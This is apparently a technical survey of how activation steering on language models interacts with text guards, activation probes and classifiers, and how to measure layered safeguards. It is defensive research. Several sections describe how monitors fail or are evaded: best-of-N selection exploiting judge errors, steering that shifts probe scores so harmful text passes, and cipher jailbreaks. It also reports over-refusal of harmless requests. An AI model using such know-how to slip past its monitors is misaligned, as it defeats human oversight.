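| Block | Send a fixed message instead of the answer | None | The user gets nothing, even after a false alarm |
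| Generate again | Write a new answer and check it, up to a set number of attempts | About 4 s per attempt | Each attempt gives a bad answer another chance to pass |
| Choose among candidates | Write N answers, score them all, deliver the highest | Small if they run in parallel, but N times the computing | The highest score may be a mistake by the judge |
| Go back | Hold back the latest 40 tokens; if the guard flags them, delete and rewrite them | 1 s at the start and 1 s per rewrite | An opening that leads to bad answers stays in place |
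| Return the warning | Add the guard's reason to the prompt and generate again | About 4 s | The model may ignore the warning |
| Change α | Raise or lower the steering strength and generate again | About 4 s | The verdict may not show which way to move α |

### What retrying costs

Suppose 20% of a steered model's answers are bad, and the guard has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 answers, the guard passes 20 of the 200 bad ones and 760 of the 800 acceptable ones. If the system blocks the rest, 2% of requests get a bad answer, 76% get an acceptable one and 22% get no answer.

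Now let the system generate again until an answer passes. If every attempt is an independent draw with the same probabilities, the delivered answers have the same mix as the 780 that passed the first time. The share of requests that get a bad answer is therefore

0.02 / 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

and the other 97.4% get an acceptable one. That looks like a good trade, since 21% more of all requests get an acceptable answer and only 0.6% more get a bad one. The system needs 1.28 attempts per request on average, but about 5% of requests need at least three and so take 12 seconds or more. (The 2% figure for blocking assumes that users give up. A user who resubmits a blocked request is retrying by hand.)

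The assumption of independent draws matters a great deal, because a request that produced one bad answer is probably more likely than others to produce another. In the extreme case, the same 20% of requests always get bad answers and the rest never do. If the guard's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, it eventually lets through a bad answer to every one of those requests.

| Policy | Bad answers delivered, independent draws | Bad answers delivered, same requests always go wrong |
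|---|---|---|
| Block | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Up to 3 attempts, then block | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| Retry until something passes | 2.6% | 20% |

Real systems presumably fall somewhere between the two columns. An operator can find out where by generating several answers to each of a few hundred requests and having people label the answers. Without that information, I would allow two or three attempts at most.

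Retrying also requires the model to sample its words, since otherwise it will write the flagged answer again.

### Choosing the highest-scoring candidate

A system can write several answers and deliver the one a judge scores highest. This works well if the judge ranks the answers accurately, but a larger set of candidates is more likely to contain an answer that the judge badly overrates. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are bad but score higher than any good answer. The user would then get such an answer 1% of the time with one candidate, about 10% of the time with 10, and about 53% of the time with 75.

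*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in simulated robot control. "Steering" here means choosing among candidate actions, not editing activations. At each decision, a model proposed N short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added known errors to the verifier's simulation, then rescored the chosen actions without those errors.

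The clearest failure came in a task where a robot had to place a frying pan and the predicted positions of objects were noisy. Raising N from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen actions from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the task, although it succeeded 100% of the time with an accurate verifier.

Khattar and colleagues selected that task because it showed the effect strongly. Across all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, more candidates still helped slightly. With the flawed verifier, going from 1 candidate to 75 raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, while an accurate verifier raised it to 49.8%. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the flawed verifier and to 4.5% with the accurate one. The flawed verifier therefore achieved about half of the accurate verifier's gain in safe completion, but only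 about a fifth of its reduction in violations.

Excluding every action that the verifier predicts to be unsafe doesn't solve this. With noisy positions, this rule still allowed an unsafe action at 95 decisions with 5 candidates and at 161 with 75. Part of the rise may come from 268 decisions at which no action was chosen with 5 candidates, because the verifier predicted that all of the first 5 were unsafe. Picking an action at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, helped modestly. At the best setting for each kind of error, it raised safe completion by 1.3 to 4.4 points over always taking the highest-scoring action.

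The same basic problem arises in text, because it occurs whenever a system picks the highest of several scores that contain errors. Khattar and colleagues cite a 2023 study of language models by Gao and colleagues, in which the true quality of the chosen response first rose and then fell as N grew. The sizes of the effects don't carry over to text, because the robot made many choices per task, each starting from where the previous one left it, while a chat system usually chooses once per answer. The verifier's errors were also artificial, and a text judge will make different ones.

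### Going back to an earlier point

As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A system that can restore an earlier state of this cache can delete the end of an answer and continue from where the deleted text began.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested deleting and rewriting flagged text on Qwen2.5-7B, without activation steering. The system hides the latest 40 tokens from the user and runs a guard every 20 tokens. If the guard flags the text, the system deletes the hidden tokens, restores the cache and writes a replacement using a corrective method, up to five times. One such method, contrastive decoding, lowers the scores of tokens that an uncensored version of the model favours.

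Without correction, the HarmBench classifier labelled 12.3% of responses as harmful. Contrastive decoding on every token cut this to 6.6% but degraded the text so much that it almost never beat GPT-4o's answers in a judge's comparison. Using contrastive decoding only after a rewind cut the harmful rate to 4.6%, and the text still beat GPT-4o's about half the time. The true rates may be higher, because the classifier missed nearly half of the harmful responses in the comparison by Wan and colleagues.

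Users waited an average of 58 tokens, including the initial buffer of 40, or about 1.4 seconds at 40 tokens per second. Activation steering might also do less damage if the system used it only after a rewind, but the methods in this experiment changed token scores or the prompt, not activations.

Vauban's *Defend Your Model*, the documentation for a software package that defends language models, describes a defence that combines rewinding with activation steering. One layer of the defence rewrites suspicious prompts, and another steers the model towards refusal when a detector fires. A third, called Guard, saves the cache at safe points. If harmful text appears despite the steering, Guard returns to the last safe point and regenerates. The documentation warns that the answer may repeat itself or become incoherent where the new text begins.

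The documentation reports that prompt rewriting blocks about 24% of attacks, steering about 70% and the two together about 88%. It also states that adding Guard blocks more, but gives no measurement to support this. The experiment by Hu and colleagues is better evidence that rewinding can work, but it doesn't show how well rewinding works on a steered model.

How far back a retry goes also matters. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) runs a guard at the end of each claim, roughly a sentence, and returns to the start of that claim if the guard flags it. The paper states a theorem that this gives the same distribution of answers as retrying whole answers until one passes. The theorem assumes that once the guard flags a partial answer, it would flag every continuation too.

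The theorem seems too strong for the published algorithm. Suppose half of all answers to the weeds question open with water and always pass, while half open with bleach and pass only 10% of the time. If the system restarts the whole answer after each flag, 5 in every 55 delivered answers, or 9%, open with bleach. If it keeps the opening and rewrites only the next claim, 50% do. A system should therefore restart from an earlier point when several rewrites fail.

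When generation stalls, C-SafeGen instead falls back on masking parts of the cache or adding noise to them to produce more varied text. The theorem doesn't cover this step. The method also provides a statistical upper limit on risk, but it calculates risk from the guard's own scores, so a dangerous answer that the guard rates as safe is counted as safe.

Lowering α after a rewind directly changes only the new tokens, because the cache still contains results that the model computed at the old steering strength. To remove the effect of the old strength, the system would have to recompute the cache for all the text it keeps, and possibly for the prompt.

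### Guards that advise the model

A guard can also explain its concern to the model and let the model write the answer. In a version of this, Hu and colleagues showed the model its flagged text after a rewind and asked for a brief self-criticism, which became the next part of the answer. The harmful rate was 4.5%, about the same as with contrastive decoding, and the text beat GPT-4o's 56% of the time instead of 50%.

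Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*, give the advice before the model answers. Their guard, GuardAdvisor, reads only the user's request. It returns a label c and an explanation e, and if it has a concern, the system puts both in front of the request x:

x′ = [Risk = c; Explanation = e] + x

The model then answers x′ under its usual rules. For the weeds question, the advice might be that the user wants to kill plants, which is harmless, and that the answer should not suggest mixing cleaning products.

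In its developers' tests, GuardAdvisor correctly handled 95% of harmless requests and 86% of harmful ones, compared with 57% and 96% for Llama Guard 3. It raises far fewer false alarms but misses more harmful requests. A false alarm also does less harm when the guard advises instead of blocking, since the user may still get a useful answer. But a correct warning protects the user less than a block does, because the model can disregard it.

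Advice from GuardAdvisor improved GPT-4o-mini's answers to two kinds of harmless request. When the request contained noise such as typing errors, a judge preferred the advised answer 63% of the time and the original 34%. When the request tested whether the model was honest about its limits, the figures were 69% and 28%. Advice can also make answers worse. With GPT-4o as the advisor, the judge preferred the original answer to noisy requests 59% of the time.

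These results don't show whether advice makes answers to harmful requests safer. Huang and colleagues support the claim that advice reduces needless refusals with two worked examples, a request for romantic writing and a question about reproductive health. The examples show that advice can have this effect, but not how often it does.

The delay is small when few requests need advice. The system took an estimated 2% to 3% longer when 0.1% of requests were harmful, and 8% to 10% longer when 10% were. The model can also start answering while the guard reads the request, and start again if the guard flags it.

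An operator could give a steered model similar advice after a guard flags its answer. But the steering would still be on when the model read the advice, so a vector that makes the model less likely to refuse might also make it less likely to follow the advice.

### Changing α after a verdict

If the steering caused the problem, the obvious remedy is to change its strength. For a model steered towards refusal, the procedure might be:

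1. If the text has collapsed, halve α and generate again.
2. If the text is readable but harmful, raise α by one step, up to the largest value that passed offline tests, and generate again.
3. If the answer is a needless refusal, lower α by one step and generate again.
4. After two failed attempts, block.

The system must check for collapse before acting on the verdict. The judge that Bosco and Srinivasan used on Llama counted collapsed text as harmful, so a system that raised α after every "harmful" verdict would keep making the collapse worse.

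Adjusting the strength is easier when the system can measure how far it is from its target. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot controller that, when steering for height, for example, compares the current height with a target and recalculates the steering coefficients at each time step. The difference gives the direction and size of the error, which can't be read from a verdict of "harmful" on a piece of text.

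Steering papers sometimes use "feedback" to mean something other than the result of an output check. In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), the feedback runs from layer to layer inside the model, and no guard checks the output.

Testing each new value of α normally requires generating another full answer. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by using the model's internal states to predict, before the answer is complete, whether a steering attempt will succeed. A reliable prediction would let a system drop a bad value of α early.

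### Checking each token against the unsteered model

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) presents DIRECTER, a method that adjusts the steering at every token without waiting for a finished answer. Its only check is a comparison with the same model's probabilities without steering, so it uses no external judge or guard.

The method is meant to make a model follow instructions such as "answer in capital letters". It multiplies the cached keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, rather than adding a vector to the residual stream. Keys help determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token, so this makes the instruction more prominent.

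Before the first token, DIRECTER steers each layer separately and ranks the layers by how much this changes the representations throughout the model. It then repeats the following steps for each token:

1. Run the model without steering and find the probability p₁ of its most likely token.
2. If the second most likely token has a probability below βp₁, use the unsteered result, because no different token could pass the test in step 4. Kang and Kim set β to 0.5.
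3. Otherwise, run the model with all layers steered and find its new most likely token.
4. Accept the steered result if the unsteered model gave that token a probability of at least βp₁.
5. If not, drop the less influential half of the steered layers and return to step 4 with the new result. If one steered layer still fails, use the unsteered result.

Suppose the unsteered model gives "Pour" a probability of 0.50 as the first token of its answer to the weeds question, "POUR" 0.30 and "CAPITAL" 0.01. DIRECTER then accepts a steered token only if its unsteered probability is at least 0.25. With all 32 layers steered, the most likely token might be "CAPITAL", which DIRECTER rejects. Steering only 16 layers might make "POUR" the most likely token instead, which passes.

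Kang and Kim steer fewer layers instead of lowering the multiplier because changing the multiplier works almost like an on/off switch. Reducing the number of steered layers weakens the effect more gradually.

On Llama-3.1-8B, DIRECTER raised the average score across three sets of instruction-following tests from 70.0 to 76.5. The best competing steering method, after tuning, reached 72.1. The clearest evidence that the check prevents damage comes from maths problems that the model had to answer in a fixed format:

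| Method | Correct format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| PASTA, a fixed-strength method, tuned | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| DIRECTER | 99.1% | 86.9% |

Varying the strength also worked better than steering any fixed number of layers throughout an answer. Kang and Kim added the same check to PASTA and another method, SpotLight, lowering each method's own strength setting after each rejection. This reduced the damage caused by the methods' recommended strengths. An operator steering with an added vector could try lowering α after each rejection, but the results may not transfer because PASTA and SpotLight both change attention.

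Some of DIRECTER's gain doesn't depend on finding the instruction. On the IFEval benchmark, accuracy was 77.5% without steering, 81.8% with DIRECTER, and 79.2% when the method amplified random tokens from the prompt. DIRECTER's gains on four other models were smaller, from 0.3 to 3.2 points.

GPT-4o-mini judged the finished texts in the experiments but played no part in generating them. It rated the underlying task as completed 91.7% of the time with DIRECTER and 84.8% of the time without steering. Ten people who rated a sample of 50 prompts found a smaller difference, 85.9% with DIRECTER and 84.0% without steering, and gave the two sets of texts the same average quality rating. The human ratings are stronger evidence that the steering did little harm than that it greatly improved the answers.

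DIRECTER generates about 16% fewer tokens per second than the unsteered model. Ranking the layers also delays the first token, from 0.03 seconds to 1.16. A user would notice this delay before a short answer, though it may be acceptable before a long one.

For safety, the main weakness is that the check treats the unsteered model as the standard. This helps it block implausible text, but it can also prevent steering from correcting a model that is confidently wrong. If the unsteered model assigns a probability of 0.90 to "Mix", which would start a dangerous answer, and 0.02 to "I", which would start a refusal, DIRECTER rejects the refusal however strongly the steering favours it. In a test on 660 prompts with an instruction to refuse risky requests, the share of correct responses rose only from 59.9% to 63.3%.

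## Checks on text compared with checks on activations

A text guard can't act until there is text to read. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, can flag a request before the model writes any text. Conditional steering uses such readings to decide when to steer. But steering changes activations as well as text, so a probe on a steered model partly measures the effect of the steering.

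### From an activation to a probability

The usual probe multiplies each number in an activation h by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

s = w·h + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

A score s of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Like a steering vector, the weights w define a direction in activation space. A researcher finds w and b by recording activations on labelled examples, such as toxic and harmless sentences, and fitting the formula to the labels, which doesn't change the language model's own weights.

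The operator can then use the probe as a kind of guard by comparing p with a threshold to decide whether to block the response. Conditional steering instead uses p to control the steering.

### A separate strength for every token

Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, present a method called DSAS, which places a probe at every steered layer and uses its probability to set the steering strength. If T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering, DSAS replaces h with

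h′ = (1 − p)h + pT(h)

When the steering adds a vector, T(h) = h + αv, and the formula reduces to h′ = h + pαv. A token with p = 0.9 gets 90% of the full steering strength, and a token with p = 0.05 gets 5%.

For steering away from toxicity, the researchers trained the probes on 32 toxic sentences and 32 harmless ones. They averaged the activations over each sentence because it is often unclear which words make a sentence toxic. With so few examples and thousands of dimensions, a probe could separate the two groups by chance, so they reduced the averages to five dimensions before fitting the probes. In use, each probe runs on one token at a time, which takes 2d + 2 operations per token at each layer, where d is the length of the activation. For Qwen2.5-7B that is about 7,000 operations, while the layer takes hundreds of millions.

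The table shows a separate classifier's toxicity ratings of the models' answers to prompts designed to provoke toxicity. Conditional Activation Steering switches a vector fully on or off. (It is usually abbreviated CAST but is unrelated to Li and Kasneci's method.) AlphaSteer learns an edit that should leave harmless inputs almost unchanged.

| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
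| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Contrastive Activation Addition, always on | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| Conditional Activation Steering | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 11.4% | 6.9% | 16.3% |

Each method ran at the strength that gave the least toxicity without lowering MMLU accuracy by more than 3% or raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by more than 5%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. DSAS also improved two other always-on methods on all three models, but on Qwen2.5-7B neither method combined with DSAS beat Conditional Activation Steering.

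DSAS probably helps because it steers harmless text very little, so the researcher can use a higher steering strength without exceeding the budget. But both parts of the budget are measured on harmless text, so they can't show how steering affects the answers that DSAS does steer.

One published example suggests that those answers can degrade badly. The researchers steered a model away from bananas and gave it a prompt about a monkey that eats them. With DSAS at twice the strength of the always-on vector, the model continued with a jumble about a text file and a variable called m. With the same DSAS setting, it continued an unrelated story about an old man normally, whereas the always-on vector turned that story into programming instructions. An operator should therefore test for incoherent text, especially in responses with high probe readings.

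### One decision per request

The detector in *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) makes one decision per request. It reads the output of a layer's feed-forward network, the part of the layer often credited with storing knowledge. It averages this output over the request's tokens, reduces it to a few dimensions, and measures its cosine similarity to the average harmful request and the average harmless one. If the similarity to the harmful average is higher by a set margin, the software steers the model towards refusal.

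On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of jailbreak prompts that got a refusal or a safe answer from 44% to 98%. The average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness fell from 89.0 to 87.4.

A detector that fires too often can do much more damage. On Gemma-3-4B, Conditional Activation Steering stopped slightly more attacks than the new method (98.6% against 97.4%), but it cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 84.7% to 24.7%, while the new method left it at 84.3%. In one example from Luo and colleagues, Conditional Activation Steering made a model refuse to work out how many grams of chips fit into a daily calorie target.

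Even a perfect detector of harmful requests would miss a dangerous answer to a harmless request. The question about weeds between paving stones is harmless, so the detector should leave the steering off, and the model could then recommend bleach and vinegar.

A probe could also read activations while the model writes its answer. Mitra (2026), in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, proposed reading them at the first few tokens of the response. In a note on the second version, Mitra says that errors in the evaluation code leave the experimental results unsupported, so they are no evidence for or against the idea. The paper also makes a theoretical argument that doesn't depend on the experiments. It argues that if a detector measures how closely activations resemble harmless ones, an attacker can evade it by finding a prompt whose activations do resemble them.

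### What each check can see

| | Probe on the request | Probe on the response | Text guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Activations on the request | Activations on each new token | Text of the request and response |
| Earliest action | Before the first token | Before the next token | After a chunk, a sentence or the whole response |
| Extra computing | A few thousand operations per token | A few thousand operations per token | A run of a second model |
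| Access needed | The model's activations | The model's activations | Text only |
| After a change of model | Needs new training | Needs new training | Still runs, but needs new error rates |
| Bleach and vinegar | Can't catch it | Can catch it if the activations mark the danger | Can catch it if the guard recognises the danger |

Activations can contain information that is hard to recover from text. If a user and a model communicate in a cipher, the text is nonsense to a guard that can't decode it, but the model must represent some of the meaning to answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, cites a 2025 finding by Youstra and colleagues that probes defend against cipher attacks better than language models do.

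A text guard can have the advantage when it knows more than the model it checks. A small model may recommend mixing bleach and vinegar because it doesn't know that they give off chlorine gas. Its activations may then contain no sign of danger for a probe to find, but a larger guard model may recognize the danger from the text.

*Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction* (Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifying about 250,000 short texts took 751 seconds with a probe on Llama-3.2-3B and 13,383 seconds with the 8B version of Llama Guard 3. Nearly all of the probe's time was presumably spent running the 3B model to produce the activations. A deployed model produces them anyway, so the probe would add far less time. Choosing a layer and training the probe took under four minutes.

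### How steering shifts a probe's score

Suppose a probe reads the residual stream at the layer where the software adds the steering vector, just after the addition. The new activation is h + αv, so the new score is

s′ = w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v)

The shift, α(w·v), is the same for every token and every text. It depends only on the steering strength and on how far the vector points in the probe's direction.

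For example, if α = 8 and w·v = 0.2, the shift is 1.6, so a score of −2 becomes −0.4 and the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.40. A probe with a threshold of 0.3 would now flag this token, although the text is the same.

The shift can also make a probe miss harmful text. If w·v = −0.2, a score of 1 becomes −0.6, and the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.35, so a probe with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags the token.

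Large shifts are most likely when the operator steers along the concept that the probe measures, which is the obvious combination to try. The refusal vector in the weeds example points from harmless prompts towards harmful ones, so a probe trained to recognise harmful prompts would probably have a positive w·v with it, and the steering would cause false alarms. Steering away from toxicity would lower a toxicity probe's score and increase its misses.

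At the steered layer, the operator can correct the probe's score exactly in two ways. One is to subtract α(w·v) from the score, or pα(w·v) if DSAS has scaled the vector by p. The other is to have the probe read the activation just before the software adds the vector. If the software steers only one layer, that activation depends only on the text, so the same text always gets the same score. A probe at a later layer is harder to correct because the layers in between transform the vector. The linear map that Ong and colleagues used to forecast side effects could only estimate the correction.

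DSAS has a version of this problem, because its probes are trained on unsteered activations but applied to activations that have already been steered at earlier layers. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that the mismatch does little harm, because if earlier layers have already moved an activation away from toxicity, the next probe gives it a lower probability of being toxic and DSAS steers it less. Probes that they trained with steering switched on performed about as well. The lower probability is sensible when the probe controls further steering, but it would be dangerous in a guard, because the text may still be toxic.

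Ermellino and colleagues show how easily steering can make a probe miss unsafe prompts. They took activations from unsafe prompts that a probe had correctly flagged, subtracted a multiple of the probe's own direction, and ran the probe again. At strengths below 4, nearly all the verdicts changed to "safe", while random directions changed almost none. Subtracting the probe's direction lowers its score by construction, and the test measured only the probe's verdict, not what the model went on to write. The result is therefore better evidence of what steering can do to a probe than of whether the model uses the direction in its own decisions, though the researchers take it as strong evidence that the model does.

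A separate text guard's verdict depends only on the request and the response, so a given pair gets the same verdict whether or not steering produced the response, apart from any randomness in the guard. Its error rates can still change, because steered text may differ from the text it was trained on.

### Are probes more robust than guard models?

Ermellino and colleagues claim that monitoring internal representations is "significantly more robust" than traditional guardrails. They tested this on three sets of English prompts: PolyGuard (policy violations in eight fields), a prompt injection benchmark, and ToxiGen (implicit hate speech). They compared probes on eight small models with ShieldGemma, Granite Guardian, two sizes of Llama Guard 3 and, for the injections only, Prompt Guard 2.

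The table gives the F1 scores for five of the fourteen comparisons. BERT is an older and much smaller language model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

| Test set | Best guard | Llama Guard 3 8B | Probe on BERT | Probe on Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media messages | 69.9 (Granite Guardian) | 62.1 | 71.6 | 79.4 |
| Finance | 87.5 (Granite Guardian) | 58.9 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 87.9 (Granite Guardian) | 81.6 | 84.8 | 95.7 |
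| Prompt injection | 68.3 (Prompt Guard 2) | 59.1 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| ToxiGen | 66.8 (Llama Guard 3 1B) | 54.0 | 68.8 | 74.4 |

The probe on Llama-3.2-3B beat every guard on all fourteen. But each probe was trained on 500 labelled examples of the same kind as the test prompts, while the guards were used as released. ShieldGemma scored 0 on finance and law, meaning it caught no unsafe prompts there. Its policy probably doesn't cover these violations, since a model trained as a safety guard is unlikely to miss every one otherwise.

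The results for BERT suggest that training on matching examples explains much of the gap. A probe on BERT is an ordinary text classifier built from a small separate model, so it doesn't monitor the internal state of the model that answers the user. It still beat the best guard on thirteen of the fourteen sets. The activations of the larger Llama model did add something, because its probe beat the BERT probe on all fourteen.

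The comparison also doesn't test robustness in the usual sense of holding up under attack or on unfamiliar data. The researchers varied the training examples and found that the scores barely changed. They trained a separate probe for each field, tested it on the same field, and used only single prompts, not responses or conversations. They didn't adapt any prompts to evade the probe or classify any activations from a steered model. The results support the more modest claim that an operator with a few hundred labelled requests can build a probe that takes little compute and suits them better than a guard with someone else's policy. To show that activations are the reason, the researchers would have to train the guards on the same 500 examples.

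### Probes and classifiers in the same system

The strongest evidence for probes comes from combining them with text classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, tests a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 together with a small external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The test data were exchanges related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each system had a threshold at which it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

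The combination could resist more attacks than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. The paper also reports that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers.

Suppose the probe checks every exchange and passes only those it flags to the classifier, and the system refuses an exchange if the classifier flags it too. If the probe flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the classifier can flag a tenth of those and the system will still refuse only 0.1%. To match that rate on its own, the classifier could flag only 0.1% of harmless exchanges, so it would need a much stricter threshold and would miss more attacks. It would also have to process about a hundred times as many exchanges. However, the classifier can't catch attacks that the probe misses.

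*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites three studies from 2025 that also found probes useful as a first check before a language model that takes more compute. None of these results includes error rates for a steered model. An operator who adds steering to such a system should recalibrate the probe, because a shift in its scores also changes how many exchanges reach the second check.

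### Why a steered model shouldn't judge itself

Another option, which takes less compute, is to ask the steered model whether its own answer is acceptable. This might be safe if the model could detect the steering and correct for it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether detecting the steering helps.

One study fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a concept vector to their activations, and to name the concept. The best, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of additions with concepts not used in training, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning, and named the concept in 71.2%. It raised no false alarms on unsteered prompts.

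The researchers then paired each of 150 factual questions with a plausible wrong answer and steered five of the models towards the wrong answers at six strengths. The table shows how often the models gave the intended wrong answer.

| Model | Before detection training | After detection training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 33.0% | 45.6% |
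| Llama-3-8B | 33.0% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 28.6% |

All five models became easier to steer, partly because strong steering often made the original models produce garbled text, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen2.5-32B's responses were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer instead, which is arguably worse for the user because a wrong answer is harder to spot than a garbled one.

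The detection training also lowered Gemma's accuracy on grade-school maths from 82.8% to 13.0%. Without steering, Qwen2.5-32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. Steering towards compliance at the highest strength raised the rate to 19% in the original model and 55% in the trained one, so the training also made the model more sensitive to steering.

No model in the experiment judged its own answers, so the results are indirect evidence about self-checking. They show that a model can report that it is being steered and still follow the steering. In tests on Gemma, the model detected steering vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as those from training, but almost none produced by an unrelated method.

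An operator who deliberately turned steering on also gains little from a report that it is on. The operator needs to know whether the answer is bad, and steering can affect the model's own judgment of that too. To reuse the same model as a judge, the operator should at least set the steering strength α to 0 and process the finished text afresh, without reusing the cache from the steered run. The vector then has no direct effect on the verdict, though the model may still have the gaps in knowledge that led to a wrong answer.

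### A theorem about perfect guards

No guard in this comparison is free of errors, which raises the question of whether a perfect one is possible. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove a theorem about this. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can produce every finite string, given some prompt and some random choices.
- The policy is a fixed set of forbidden strings.
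- The guard is an algorithm that reads the prompt and the output and always reaches a verdict.

A perfect guard blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. By the theorem, such a guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine for every string whether the policy forbids it. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would ever perform a harmful action when run is not, because no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop.

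If the policy is decidable, the algorithm that decides it is a perfect guard. Conversely, suppose a perfect guard exists. To find out whether the policy forbids a string, one can try prompts and random choices one after another until the model produces that string, then run the guard on it. The search always ends because the model can produce every string, so the policy is decidable.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a list of exceptions could correct any finite number of them, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. A guard that blocks all forbidden outputs therefore also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

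Checks on activations have this limit too. Once the weights and the steering are fixed, the prompt and the output determine the activations, so an algorithm can compute a probe's verdict from those two texts.

In practice, the theorem rules out much less than its title suggests. A deployed model has a maximum output length, so it can produce only finitely many texts, and a perfect guard exists in principle as an enormous list. The list would be too long to write, but that limit doesn't come from the theorem. The theorem also concerns the number of strings a guard misjudges, not how often those strings occur. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output while blocking permitted ones at an arbitrarily low rate. A guard that misjudges infinitely many strings can therefore make almost no mistakes in use, so the theorem gives no reason to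 expect a miss rate of 10% rather than 0.1%.

Amer and colleagues recommend that a requirement specify a tolerated error rate, under a stated kind of use and a stated attacker, instead of demanding that a system never produce certain content. They also point out that a rule can be enforced perfectly when the harm is a specific action that a monitor can see and stop. For instance, if a steered agent must never delete files, software that intercepts every delete command can enforce the rule without judging the text that led to it.

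## Measuring what a guard adds to a steered model

Testing steering and a guard separately doesn't show how safe a model will be with both. Steering may remove only answers that the guard would have blocked anyway, or it may change the wording of the remaining harmful answers so that the guard misses more of them. Evaluators therefore have to test the model with neither, with each alone, and with both.

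### Four conditions, same requests

The experiment runs the same requests under four conditions: neither steering nor a guard, steering only, guard only, and both. The table shows invented results for 1,000 harmful requests.

| Harmful answers delivered | Guard off | Guard on |
|---|---|---|
| Steering off | 200 | 20 |
| Steering on | 80 | 8 |

Studies of steering usually report only the left-hand column, where harmful answers fall from 200 to 80. An operator who already steers wants to know what a guard would add, which is the fall from 80 to 8. The right-hand column is the relevant one for an operator who already has a guard, and there steering removes only 12 harmful answers.

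Harmless requests have to go through all four conditions too, because a system that refused everything would get a perfect score in this table. People who don't know which condition produced each answer should label the answers at every steering strength α the operator might use, and put collapsed text in its own category.

A guard that only blocks doesn't alter the text, so one unsteered and one steered answer per request are enough to compare all four conditions (steered or unsteered, with or without the guard). The researcher saves both answers, runs the guard on them and counts how many it would have blocked. A guard that triggers a retry changes the text, so it needs its own run.

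### What gets past both layers

If s is the share of steered answers that are harmful and c is the conditional catch rate, the share of harmful answers that reach users is

s(1 − c)

If 8% of answers are still harmful after steering and the guard catches 90% of those, 0.8% remain. If it catches only 60%, 3.2% remain. In the invented example, the guard alone let through 2%, so at a catch rate of 60% the operator would deliver fewer harmful answers by switching the steering off, and at 75% it would make no difference.

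The guard's catch rate could well fall, because the harmful answers that remain after steering aren't a random sample. Suppose steering turns the 120 most blatant ones into refusals, and the guard would have caught all 120. The remaining 80 then include all 20 that the guard misses, so its catch rate drops from 90% to 75% even though steering has added no new misses. The rate could fall below 75% only if steering made the guard miss answers it used to catch, perhaps by making them blander, or created new harmful answers that it misses.

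Multiplying failure rates from separate tests gives far too optimistic a result. Steering alone fails on 8% of requests and the guard alone on 2%, and their product is 0.16%, a fifth of the 0.8% that gets through even at a catch rate of 90%. Both layers tend to fail on the requests that the bare model is willing to answer, so their failures are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact rate at which two layers with failure rates p₁ and p₂ fail together on the same inputs:

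p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the layers' failures. Even a modest ρ of 0.17 raises the joint failure rate from 0.16% to 0.8%. But the formula assumes that each layer gets the same input as it would alone, and a guard behind a steered model reads different answers than it would behind an unsteered one. An operator therefore can't use the formula to skip measuring the fourth condition.

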